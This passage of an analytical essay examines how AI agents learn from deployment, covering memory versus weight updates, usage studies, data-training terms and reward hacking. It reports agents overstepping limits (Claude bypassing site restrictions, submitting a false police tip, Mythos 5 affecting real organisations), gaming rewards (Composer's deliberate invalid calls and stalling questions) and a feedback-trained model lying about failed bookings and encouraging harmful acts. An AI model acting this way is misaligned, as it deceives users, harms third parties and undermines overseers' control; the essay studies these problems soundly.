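| Weights updated with GRPO | 37.0% |
| Earlier attempts in the context | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

Over a few dozen tasks, Lambert's approach of keeping experience in context gained more than twice as much as training with GRPO did. But the longest series had only 44 tasks, and on it the two scored about the same, at 32.7 percent for context and 33.1 percent for GRPO. GRPO also had 16 attempts from each starting point, which real work would not allow.

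Training mainly made the agents more careful. Without it, agents with earlier attempts in their context looked up less because they already knew where to find things, but they also skipped checks that the new task needed. In the database series, they increasingly submitted a repair without running any queries first. When Mirtaheri and colleagues added GRPO training, the agents went back to querying and still saved time on familiar lookups. The researchers did not test whether the extra checks caused the extra successes.

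I think Lambert is right about the facts and procedures of a workplace, and Patel is right about the habits that decide how an agent uses them. The Frozen Lake result supports this view, since the model did better after training on the lessons than it did by reading them. Even advocates of memory admit that it does not work well yet. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) starts from the premise that current agents cannot reliably improve over long deployments. Lambert accepts that work such as novel biological research requires behaviours that models have to learn through training. Patel wrote in November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, that he now expects superintelligence by 2030. But later that month, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he maintained that missing learning abilities still make models less productive.

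### Forgetting old skills

A model's skills all share the same weights, so a change that improves one can damage another. Researchers call severe damage of this kind catastrophic forgetting. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), Harrington, Saxena and colleagues compared eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B and found that none avoided catastrophic forgetting under all conditions.

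The model was taught tool use first, then financial questions, then biology. GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights, improved quickly on finance but lost almost all of that gain during the biology stage. Experience kept in notes can evidently be lost too, if new edits replace old ones. A form of self-distillation was the only method that ended with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

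The ranking changed when the model had to learn facts that had changed on Wikipedia. Self-distillation did badly, and the model's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Among the methods that update weights, GRPO did best on this test. But it made the model worse at predicting share prices from company filings, where the reward is mostly noise. Feedback from deployment can involve both changing facts and noisy rewards, so a developer cannot choose a method only because it causes the least forgetting.

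Training a model on its own responses (on-policy training) seems to limit the loss of general ability. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the training step described above, reports general instruction-following scores for Qwen3-1.7B before and after it learned the game Frozen Lake. The model scored 67.3 before training, 67.1 after training on its own responses, and 65.1 after training on responses from the copy that had the lessons. These were short runs on one simple game, and small losses could add up over hundreds of updates.

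Sutton is more optimistic. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. This algorithm keeps resetting a few little-used units of a network. Sutton and his colleagues developed it for a related problem, in which networks gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. None of the experiments above used it on a language model.

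### Merging what different customers' agents have learned

Suppose one bank requires approval for refunds above $100 and another for refunds above $500. With notes, the developer can give each bank its own file. With weights, the developer might train a separate copy for each bank and then average the changes:

w = w₀ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂) / 2

Here w₀ is the original set of weights, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes learned at each bank. The merged model contains each change at half strength, or at one hundredth if there are 100 banks. Half of a change probably won't produce half of a skill, because a network's output does not vary in proportion to its weights. The developer could instead train one model on everyone's sessions, as Cursor does, but that mainly teaches the model what customers have in common. Patel concedes that pooling separately trained copies may be harder than updating one user's weights.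 He expects somebody to solve this problem but does not propose a method.

Pooling users' experience also lets one user's sabotage reach the others. Patel asks how a developer would stop a user from planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, in a model that learns from everyone.

Keeping the copies separate avoids both problems, but it costs more and makes it harder for customers to change supplier. Patel estimates that a large model runs efficiently only when it generates more than 2,400 sequences at once, so a private copy for one person could need over 100 times as much computing power per answer. A low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights like the ones Mirtaheri and colleagues trained, costs less. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an adapter of rank 32 adds only 1.6 percent more numbers. Many customers can then share the large model, although a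 small adapter may not hold everything an agent learns in a year.

Notes are easier to share than weights, but some models benefit from them more than others. In Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B won 23.8 percent of games with its own lessons and 18.0 percent with those of the larger Qwen3-4B. Ye and colleagues found that a larger model's lessons could even make smaller models worse. A fact such as a bank's refund limit is probably easier to pass on than a strategy suited to the model that devised it.

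### Can a note record cause and effect?

An agent that tries something, sees the result and writes it down has interventional experience, wherever it keeps the record. A model with good notes may predict the results of its actions well, which would answer the original objection that such systems cannot. A sceptic can still say that the model itself has learned nothing, and that is true of its weights.

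The hard part for the agent is working out what the note should say. In the bank study, the larger gains came from corrections, which are closer to reading an expert's answer than to running an experiment. The verdict condition is the better test, and success there rose only from 6.4 to 10.3 percent. The agent also has to guess which action mattered when it writes the rule, which is known as the credit assignment problem.

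Such guesses can help even when they are wrong. The sample lessons from Sokoban that Dong, Ye and colleagues print describe X as an obstacle and walking to the square marked O as the way to win. X is actually the box, which the player has to push onto O. With lessons extracted in this way, the model won more than twice as many games as before, perhaps because the lessons also included an instruction to check each move against the board. Training then copies the false explanation into the weights along with the useful habit of checking moves.

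An agent that later reads its own stored guess as an expert's finding can also fall back into the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described. Tablan and colleagues reduce this risk by letting the agent save notes only after the verdict, and Dong, Ye and colleagues warn the model that its lessons may be wrong. But an agent that trusts a note enough to skip the check will not discover that the note is out of date.

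A note could preserve the evidence as well as the conclusion. For example, a note that recommends running the tests first could add, "On 80 hard tasks, chosen at random, 20 of 40 succeeded with tests first and 12 of 40 without." A later agent could then judge how strong the case is and add its own results. Spark already does part of this by counting repeated contributions as support for a rule.

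## Which tasks deployed agents do and how much is at stake

Notes and new weights can preserve only experience an agent has had. How much agents can learn about cause and effect from deployment therefore depends on which tasks people give them and what people let them change.

### A million tool calls

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* in February 2026. The study covers a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) made in late 2025 and early 2026 through the interface that other companies' software uses to reach Claude.

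Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent. About 80 percent of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a rule that a human must approve actions. In 73 percent, a human appeared to be involved in some way. Only 0.8 percent, or about 8,000 calls in the sample, appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer.

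Claude itself made these judgements. It read each call together with the instructions and conversation that led up to it. It also scored the call from 1 to 10 for risk, where 1 means that a mistake would have no consequences, and for autonomy, where a high score means that the agent was working independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. These are some of the groups with high scores for risk or autonomy:

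| Group of similar tool calls | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Planting disguised backdoors that steal access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

Some of these actions may have had no real effects. Anthropic believes many of the riskiest calls were security tests, and it cannot tell whether anyone executed the trades.

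### What the classification can miss

The figure for human involvement is probably too high. When Anthropic checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it said nobody was involved, but it sometimes saw involvement where there was none. This is an easy mistake when, for example, an agent moderates a message that a person wrote. However, a customer's staff may review an agent's work in ways that Anthropic cannot see.

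Counting calls also gives more weight to long tasks. If a programming task takes 50 calls and any other task takes 5, programming could account for half of all calls but only one in 11 tasks. The groups also omit activities that only a few customers carry out, which may include some of the most unusual experience.

Claude judged each call separately, so it could not trace a call's consequences through the rest of the session. A call that deployed a faulty update to a payment system would count as reversible because an engineer can undo the update within minutes, even though it may have blocked thousands of purchases by then. Sending a harmless email would count as irreversible.

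### Eight million irreversible actions

A small share of a very large number can still be large. If a developer could use the logs of a billion tool calls, which contracts and privacy rules may not allow, 0.8 percent of them would be:

0.008 × 1,000,000,000 = 8,000,000 irreversible actions

Many of these may be nearly identical emails. If 95 percent were routine messages such as delivery notices, 400,000 irreversible actions of other kinds would remain. The developer could learn precisely how customers respond to a delivery notice, but the 7.6 million routine messages would provide almost no evidence about the effect of cancelling a contract.

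Classification errors matter more when an event is rare. Suppose Claude catches every irreversible action but wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the reversible ones. If only 0.3 percent of actions were irreversible, Claude would flag about 0.8 percent, and about five of every eight flagged actions would be false alarms.

Reversible actions are in some ways better for learning, because an agent can try several ways of editing a file and undo them. But developers can reproduce much of this work in simulation. Deployment adds more where the outcome depends on people's reactions, which are harder to simulate. Customer service and sales, where these reactions matter most, each made up no more than a few percent of the calls.

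### Whole sessions and other companies' agents

Anthropic can follow complete sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent. Its paper *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The main purpose was to write, fix or test code or to direct other agents in 56 percent of sessions, to operate software in 17 percent, to plan or explore in 14 percent, and to analyze data or write prose in 13 percent.

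The mix of tasks changed quickly over the seven months. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent. Operating software, which includes deploying and monitoring it, rose from 14 to 21 percent, and analysis and writing rose from about 10 to 20 percent. Monitoring a running system lets an agent see how its changes perform with real traffic. If it only edits code, it may see no results except those of its own tests.

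Users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. A typical user message led to about ten actions. Most of the choices the agent tested were therefore about commands and code, and few were about whether a project was worth doing.

The data contain little about later effects. Anthropic judged success from the transcripts, using evidence such as passing tests, saved changes or a user's confirmation, and did not observe whether anyone later used the code. The study also excludes non-interactive use, which is a substantial share of activity.

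Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, counted systems instead of calls or sessions. They surveyed developers of 86 deployed systems and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. The systems covered 26 fields, and each could be in more than one. Of the systems, 48 percent were in technology, 44 percent in finance and banking, and 42 percent in corporate services.

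Finance appears far more prominent in the survey than in Anthropic's data, possibly because the survey gives a bank's small internal agent the same weight as a coding product with a million users. The respondents also came largely from the researchers' professional networks, so the percentages are not reliable estimates for the whole industry. Even if agents work in many fields, they could get most of their experience in one. The mix of tasks also varies by provider. Anthropic cites a 2025 analysis by Yang and colleagues, which found that productivity and learning tasks dominated at the AI search company Perplexity.

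Most of the surveyed agents had little freedom. According to Pan and colleagues, 68 percent took at most ten steps before a human intervened, and 47 percent took fewer than five. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 used a workflow fixed in advance. One agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews the medical need, then identifies risks, so developers cannot learn from its logs whether another order would work better. Agents have improved a lot since the survey ended, so developers have probably relaxed some of these limits.

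### Users choose the tasks

People tend to give an agent tasks they expect it to manage. Randomness in the agent's actions does not correct for this, because users decide which situations the agent meets.

Suppose a law firm has 1,000 routine contracts and 300 unusual ones to review. An agent can work from a checklist, which succeeds on 95 percent of the routine contracts and 40 percent of the unusual ones. It can also read each contract from scratch, which succeeds on 90 percent of the routine contracts and 70 percent of the unusual ones. The firm gives the agent 900 of the routine contracts but only 15 of the unusual ones.

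| Contracts | Success with checklist | Success reading from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| The 915 that the agent gets | 94% | 90% |
| All 1,300 | 82% | 85% |

If the agent picks a method at random for each contract, its log will correctly show that the checklist works better on the contracts it gets. But a developer who applied that result to all of the firm's contracts would choose the wrong method. Recording which contracts were unusual would help only a little, because the agent would have tried each method on just seven or eight unusual ones.

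Users also decide when to give up. When Claude Code sessions ran into trouble, users whom Anthropic rated as novices abandoned 19 percent of them without the agent writing any code, while other users abandoned 5 to 7 percent that way. The log of an abandoned session contains the failure but not the approach that would have worked.

The work users give agents changes over time. Anthropic estimated what each session's work would have cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose by 27 percent in seven months. The estimates are rough, but the rise suggests that people gave the agent more valuable work as the models improved and users gained experience.

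### Reviewers stop mistakes before they do damage

Some of the agents that Pan and colleagues describe can only read a company's live systems and write bug reports. Others recommend a command, and an engineer decides whether to run it. If the engineer refuses, the log shows that an expert thought the command was bad, but it doesn't show what the command would have done.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 faulty commands. Of these, 900 are obviously dangerous and would cause damage 80 percent of the time, while 100 look harmless and would cause damage 10 percent of the time. Reviewers stop 99 percent of the dangerous-looking commands and half of the others. About 59 commands run, and about 12 of them (21 percent) cause damage. Without the reviewers, the rate would have been 73 percent. A model that learned only from the commands that ran would greatly underestimate how often faulty commands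 would cause damage if no one reviewed them.

The reviewers' corrections can fill part of this gap. In Claude Code, 32 percent of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or correct the agent. But these corrections, like other advice from users, may be wrong.

Supervision also varies with task complexity and user experience. In calls to its models from other companies' software, Anthropic found apparent human involvement in 87 percent of calls for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for highly complex ones. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for people who had used it for 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to let the agent act first and step in when something goes wrong,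 which leaves more real consequences in the log.

Some consequences appear too late for any reviewer to catch. The team behind the insurance agent told Pan and colleagues that feedback comes only through events such as financial losses or delayed approvals for patients.

### Actions that developers cannot let agents try

An agent has to vary its actions before anyone can compare their effects, but nobody can let it delete a customer's only backup half the time as an experiment.

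Even mild exploration on live websites has caused trouble. In July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The website's records marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

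The episode would have been of little use as an experiment. The model could have seen how the web page responded to the form, but nobody checked what had happened to the tip until nearly 12 weeks later. To learn from such actions, a developer has to track their effects in other organisations, which may not know they are part of a test.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal. Fortune reports that in most cases Claude could not complete a task as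 given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026). The cutoff is to last until the company can guarantee control of its agents, according to *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026).

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has also changed its practice and no longer provides internet access as standard in its cyber tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left the real internet available, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond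 the test and affected real people and organisations.

These incidents happened in testing or internal use, and Anthropic's restriction covers its own evaluations, not its customers' agents. But if developers explore less on live systems, they will depend more on what happens in customers' sessions, where the customers suffer the consequences of mistakes.

An agent can learn to avoid a kind of accident without causing one. It can read accident reports, and a developer can let it delete a simulated company's backup. Agents will probably keep relying on text and simulation to learn about the most serious harms, even if deployment teaches them a great deal about everyday work.

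### What the millionth agent adds

In December 2025, Patel suggested that learning from deployment has diminishing returns as the number of agents grows. The first 1,000 agents working as consultants would each learn a lot, and the next 1,000 would learn less. He doubted that the millionth would see anything very important that the other 999,999 had missed.

Patel thought the gains might follow a power law in the number of agents n. If the error rate were proportional to n^(−0.3), an exponent chosen only for illustration, going from 1,000 agents to 2,000 would cut errors by 19 percent, while adding 1,000 agents to a million would cut them by 0.03 percent.

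A reader of Patel's essay agreed that consulting might not have many rare cases, but said many other jobs do. In AI research or physical work, even the billionth copy of an agent might encounter something new and important. Rare cases can also determine whether an agent replaces a worker or only assists one, so learning to handle them may be very valuable even if they make up little of the work.

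Which view is right depends on the job. If p_i is the share of tasks that are of kind i, the chance that the next task is of a kind that no agent has met in n earlier tasks is:

Σ p_i · (1 − p_i)^n

The table compares two invented jobs. One has 100 equally common kinds of task. In the other, 100 common kinds make up 90 percent of the work, and a million rare kinds share the remaining 10 percent.

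| Tasks that agents have done | Chance of a new kind, 100 common kinds only | Chance of a new kind, with a million rare kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 46% |
| 1,000 | Under 0.01% | 10% |
| 1 million | Practically zero | 9% |
| 10 million | Practically zero | 4% |

Agents in the job without rare kinds of task have seen nearly every kind after 1,000 tasks, while a million tasks in the job with rare kinds barely reduce the chance of meeting a new one.

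However, an agent can't learn what works from meeting a rare kind of task once. By the rule of thumb used earlier for Cursor's A/B test, detecting a rise in success from 80 to 90 percent takes about 400 tasks in all. Each rare kind comes up once in 10 million tasks, so agents would need to do about 4 billion tasks to meet each one 400 times on average. A model that can generalise from similar cases would need fewer.

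The calculation also assumes that agents receive the same mix of tasks as human workers. If people hand over all the common tasks but only 5 percent of the rare ones, as the law firm did with its unusual contracts, the estimate rises from 4 billion tasks to about 72 billion. Returns could diminish even in a job with many rare cases, because people keep most of those cases.

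## Which usage data developers may train on

Even when an agent encounters a rare case, the company that made the model may be unable to learn from it. Suppose an insurer's agent, which runs on Claude, rejects a claim, and the customer wins an appeal three months later. The insurer has the whole record. Anthropic processed the agent's text, but its standard contract forbids it to train on that text. Anthropic also normally deletes the text within 30 days and may never hear about the appeal.

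### Personal and business accounts

Developers set different rules for personal accounts than for organisations. Many organisations use a model through an API, an interface that lets their own software send it requests. The table gives three developers' main terms in the second half of 2026.

| Developer and account | Trains on the data by default? | Who can change this | How long it keeps the data |
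|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, personal | Yes | The user | Up to 5 years with training on, 30 days with it off |
| Anthropic, business and API | No | An administrator, for coding sessions | Usually 30 days for the API, up to 2 years for shared sessions |
| OpenAI, personal | Yes | The user | No period in its training policy |
| OpenAI, business and API | No | The organisation's owner, with exceptions | ChatGPT business chats until someone deletes them, or a limit that an Enterprise owner sets |
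| SpaceXAI, users of Grok | Yes | The user | No period in its training summary |

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that for ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, "we may use your content to train our models", and explains how to opt out. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of November 2026, set the opposite rule for businesses: "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services."

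Google's 2025 terms for the Gemini API, its service for programmers, let the company use prompts and answers from the free version to improve its products, but not those from the paid version. In the consumer Gemini app, an activity setting controlled whether Google trained on a user's chats, and Google kept chats for up to three years if human reviewers had read them.

Under its earlier privacy policy, Anthropic trained on a consumer chat only if the user opted in or reported it, or if the company flagged it for a safety review. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (Anthropic, 28 August 2025) introduced a training setting for the Free, Pro and Max plans, which also covers Claude Code on those accounts. Existing users had until 8 October to choose, after which they could not use Claude until they did. Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice, while Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai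 switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. The default probably strongly affects how much data Anthropic gets, because many people don't change default settings.

Developers may still use some data from users who opt out of training. If an OpenAI user who has opted out presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic's consumer terms contain a similar exception. From these users, a developer may therefore receive mainly the conversations that pleased or annoyed them enough to press a button. If a user opts out after Anthropic has started training on their chats, those chats remain in models already trained and in training runs already under way, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*.

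### What the permitted logs leave out

Developers who have permission to train on a session may still lack a complete log of it. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that training data excludes raw content from connectors, which link Claude to outside services such as Google Drive, unless someone copies that content into the conversation. Suppose Claude looks up an order through a connector, sees that the parcel has arrived and refuses a refund. The training data may then include the refusal but not the fact that the parcel had arrived, which leaves a developer with the same problem as the hockey coach who could not see injuries.

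The exclusion probably affects coding less, because Claude Code can read files and run tests without a connector. Office work often depends on outside services, so its logs are more likely to have gaps.

OpenAI has a separate setting for training on "full environments" in Codex, a term the policy does not define. If an environment includes the user's files and installed software, OpenAI could use it to restart a real task and let a model try again, which it could not do with an ordinary log.

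Privacy protections can also prevent developers from linking an action to its later effects. Anthropic removes the user's identity from feedback before using it and does not combine the feedback with the user's other conversations. If someone returns a month later and reports in a new chat that Claude's advice failed, Anthropic may be unable to connect the report to the advice. Keeping data for five years helps a developer learn about delayed effects only if it can match the action to the outcome.

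Permission to keep data is also separate from permission to train on it. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* allow the company to retain and review what business customers do with designated models, even if a customer has an agreement that Anthropic will keep nothing. The clause covers safety reviews and does not mention training.

### Cursor's data in Grok 4.6

Grok 4.6 is the clearest disclosed case of a general-purpose model learning from another product's usage records. SpaceX and Cursor announced a partnership in April 2026, and SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, within days of the model's release. Semafor put the price at $60 billion and expected Cursor's data to help SpaceX compete with Anthropic and OpenAI on coding.

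SpaceXAI discloses "supplemental training on anonymized Cursor workflow data" in a footnote to its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). The card places supplemental training before the model learned from example sessions and by reinforcement learning. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), updated on 12 August to cover Grok 4.6, instead places the Cursor data in "post-training and fine-tuning". Neither document explains whether the model learned to predict the records or was rewarded based on what happened in them. If it learned to predict them, the problem of hidden reasons also applies.

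Training on a batch of old logs differs from online reinforcement learning because the developer cannot see how people react to the new behaviour until it has released the model and collected more logs. The data for Grok 4.6 ran up to June, about six weeks or more before the release, whereas a round of Composer's live training takes about five hours. According to the public summary, SpaceXAI also continuously refines the model on newer data, which could mean anything from occasional batches to live updates.

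The documents do not show how much the Cursor data helped. At the same effort setting, Grok 4.6 scored 69.9 percent on CursorBench, compared with 66.7 percent for Grok 4.5. Scores rose more on two coding tests less closely tied to Cursor, from 54.0 to 65.9 percent on DeepSWE and from 15.7 to 26.0 percent on Terminal-Bench. The data may still have helped, because Grok 4.5 had already learned from trillions of tokens of Cursor data. Grok 4.6 also had a longer supplemental training run, new model-generated examples and a better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. To isolate the effect of the Cursor data, SpaceXAI would have to train the model twice, with and without it, and it has published no such comparison.

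It is also unclear which models' actions the data contain. Cursor's users can choose models from several companies, including Anthropic. Under Anthropic's standard commercial terms, customers may not use its services to train competing models without its approval, and Anthropic may not train on what those customers send and receive. A session in which Claude worked inside Cursor could therefore be off limits for training by either company. Large customers may have negotiated different terms.

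Before the purchase, Cursor had a privacy mode that kept users' code out of training. Cursor did not mention privacy settings when it announced that the sale was complete. SpaceXAI's summary mentions opt-outs for interactions with Grok, but not which Cursor users' records went into the model or what those users had agreed to. Removing names from the records does not establish what users agreed to.

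### What the EU's form asks about user data

SpaceXAI published the summary because the European Union requires developers of general-purpose models to describe their training data. It answered yes to the questions on the EU's form about whether it trained on users' interactions with the model and whether it used data from its other products. It named only Grok when describing the products involved, and listed the Cursor data elsewhere on the form.

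On the form, developers choose a broad band for the total amount of text, and SpaceXAI ticked "more than 10 trillion tokens". The form has no questions about how much of this text came from users, how many users opted out, or whether the records include the results of an agent's actions. Other developers answer the same questions, so their summaries can show that they used deployment data and roughly where it came from, but need not show how much a model learned from it.

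### Why consequential work is often missing

All of the tool calls in Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, including the riskiest and the irreversible ones, came through its API. By default, Anthropic does not train on API traffic. Anthropic could study these calls, but studying them does not train a model on them.

OpenAI has agreed to supply ChatGPT Enterprise to US government agencies from October 2026 to the end of 2028, and it does not train on business data from that product.

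Suppose an agent runs a million sessions, 100,000 of them consequential. Personal accounts produce 60 percent of the ordinary sessions but 10 percent of the consequential ones. The developer may train on 70 percent of sessions from personal accounts and 2 percent of sessions from businesses.

| | Ordinary sessions | Consequential sessions |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Available for training | 385,200 | 8,800 |
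| Available if businesses shared 20 percent | 450,000 | 25,000 |

In a hypothetical example, consequential sessions make up 10 percent of the work but only 2.2 percent of the available data. If businesses shared 20 percent of their sessions, the number of available consequential sessions would almost triple, while the number of ordinary ones would rise by only 17 percent. The real shares are not public, but the example shows why a developer might pay more for a bank's logs than for another million personal chats.

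Businesses can still learn from their own logs. A bank can keep notes for its agents, and where Anthropic offers fine-tuning (further training of a model on a customer's data), the terms let the bank train a model solely for its own use. But the lessons from that bank's mistakes don't reach other banks or the next general model.

### Discounts, pressure and the developer's own staff

OpenAI already gives some customers free tokens for sharing their data. Its *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* lists daily allowances for eligible organisations of up to a million tokens on larger models and 10 million on smaller ones, with lower limits for newer or smaller accounts. If a million tokens cost $5, the allowance on larger models would be worth about $1,800 a year, which might persuade a small start-up to share its data, but not a bank.

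The offer also seems poorly suited to collecting consequential experience. Enterprise customers and organisations that have arranged for OpenAI to retain none of their data cannot share their inputs and outputs through it. OpenAI tells participants not to include "sensitive, confidential, or proprietary information". The free allowance does not cover tool use, which is how agents act.

Anthropic's programme is aimed more directly at agents. *About the Development Partner Program* describes how an organisation can let Anthropic train on its Claude Code sessions. In mid-2025, Anthropic offered participants a 30 percent discount that ended if they left, but by November 2026 the programme's description no longer mentioned a discount. The programme covers only Claude Code sessions that go through Anthropic's own API, so a company cannot use it to share the work of a customer-service or finance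 agent. Even if it succeeded, a programme like this would mostly add data on coding, where agents already have the most experience.

In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel expects customers to have stronger incentives to allow training on their data if real use becomes the main way that models improve. Developers might subsidise customers who allow it, especially for difficult and valuable work, or withhold their best models from those who refuse. A bank that now has little reason to share its logs might do so if refusing meant using a weaker model than its competitors. It would still need the right to share its own customers' information, whatever incentive the developer offered.

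Developers have more freedom to use data from their own staff. They can record an employee's whole session, including what each tool returned, and check months later whether the work proved sound. They can also start collecting this data before they release a model. Patel notes that Anthropic used its model Mythos internally from February 2026 and released it in June, which gave the company four months of usage that no customer had to approve. SpaceXAI already has employees create training data when it cannot find suitable data elsewhere, although its summary does not describe how much of this data comes from their ordinary work.

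The main limitation is the kind of work these employees do. An AI company's staff can give an agent plenty of experience with software, experiments and computer systems, but few of them treat patients or settle insurance claims. SpaceXAI may have access to a wider range of work because its parent company builds rockets and satellites. Its model card mentions rocket design as work agents could speed up, but the engineering training it describes took place in purpose-built environments.

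## What agents learn wrongly from user feedback

A developer with permission to train on a session still has to turn it into a reward, and training makes the model better at whatever raises that reward. User approval usually goes with success at the task, but not always. A model can also raise its reward without pleasing users or completing the task. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its reward in a way its designers did not want.

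### How Composer avoided bad scores

Cursor's live training of Composer produced the small gains described earlier, but Jackson and colleagues report that it also taught the model two reward hacks. Cursor's software originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never earn a negative reward.

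If success gets a reward of 1 and failure gets −1, a real attempt at a task with a 20 percent chance of success averages −0.6. A discarded broken call changes the weights no more than a reward of 0 would, so it scores better than a real attempt. On a task with a 90 percent chance of success, a real attempt averages 0.8 and is the better choice. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken calls as negative examples. A penalty of −0.5 would have been too small, because a broken call would still have scored better than a real attempt at the harder task.

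In the other hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward came from its edits, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward function kept the incentive to ask in place however rarely Composer edited. Without a fix, the editing rate would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate, but it has not published the new formula. Penalising every question would be a crude fix, since too large a penalty would teach the model to guess what ambiguous requests mean.

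A trick like this starts out rare. To predict which habits will spread, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a replicator equation, borrowed from population genetics. The textbook version is:

dp/dt = k · p(1 − p) · s

Here p is the share of attempts that use the trick, s is how much more reward it earns than the alternatives, and k is a constant that depends on the training method. If k · s is 0.05 per update, a trick that appears in 1 percent of attempts will appear in half of them after about 92 updates, or 19 days at Composer's pace of five hours per update. If s is negative, the trick gradually disappears.

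The Beam team fitted the constant in their equation on a single training run. The equation then predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions, using only measurements from before reinforcement learning began. A developer could use these predictions to check a new reward before deploying it, but only for misbehaviours they already know to measure.

### Whether real users expose cheating

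Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, but argue that it is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark reveals the cheating. Real users are less forgiving because they are trying to get work done, so Cursor treats each hack as a bug report about its training system.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) supports the first half of this argument with a theorem. If a sandbox copies only the actions that serve the task, selection favours an agent that always puts the task first over one that sometimes puts another objective first. This holds whatever objectives the designers built in, because selection acts only on behaviour. For example, an agent that deletes a failing test could do well in a sandbox that checks only whether the remaining tests pass. A user who saw the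 deletion would probably undo it.

However, both of Composer's hacks arose among real users. A broken tool call presumably annoyed the person waiting for help, but Cursor's software threw the example away, so it had no effect on the reward. Jackson and colleagues warn that a model can exploit every part of the system, from the way the software collects data to the reward formula. They are right that raising the reward leads to a better model "by definition" if the reward truly captures what users want, but the hacks occurred because it did not. User feedback also misses problems that users don't notice.

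### Simulated users who reward lies

Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what happens when users cannot see a failure in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small and now long-outdated model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from language models playing the users. In one setting, a user asked for a booking and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to react badly when told about the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York.

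In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. When only 2 percent of users would reward encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from their background and encourage them, while giving the others proper advice.

These users were vulnerable despite being rare, because a policy can act differently in each context. If encouragement earns +1 from the 2% of users who are susceptible and −1 from everyone else, offering it to everybody earns −0.96 on average. Offering it only to the susceptible users earns +1 from them and leaves the reward from everyone else unchanged. If the susceptible users had previously given −1 to sound advice, the average reward across all users rises by 0.04, which would look like a small improvement in an A/B test.

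Williams and colleagues found the behaviour hard to remove. Mixing safety examples into the training reduced the harm only slightly but raised the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using a judge model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

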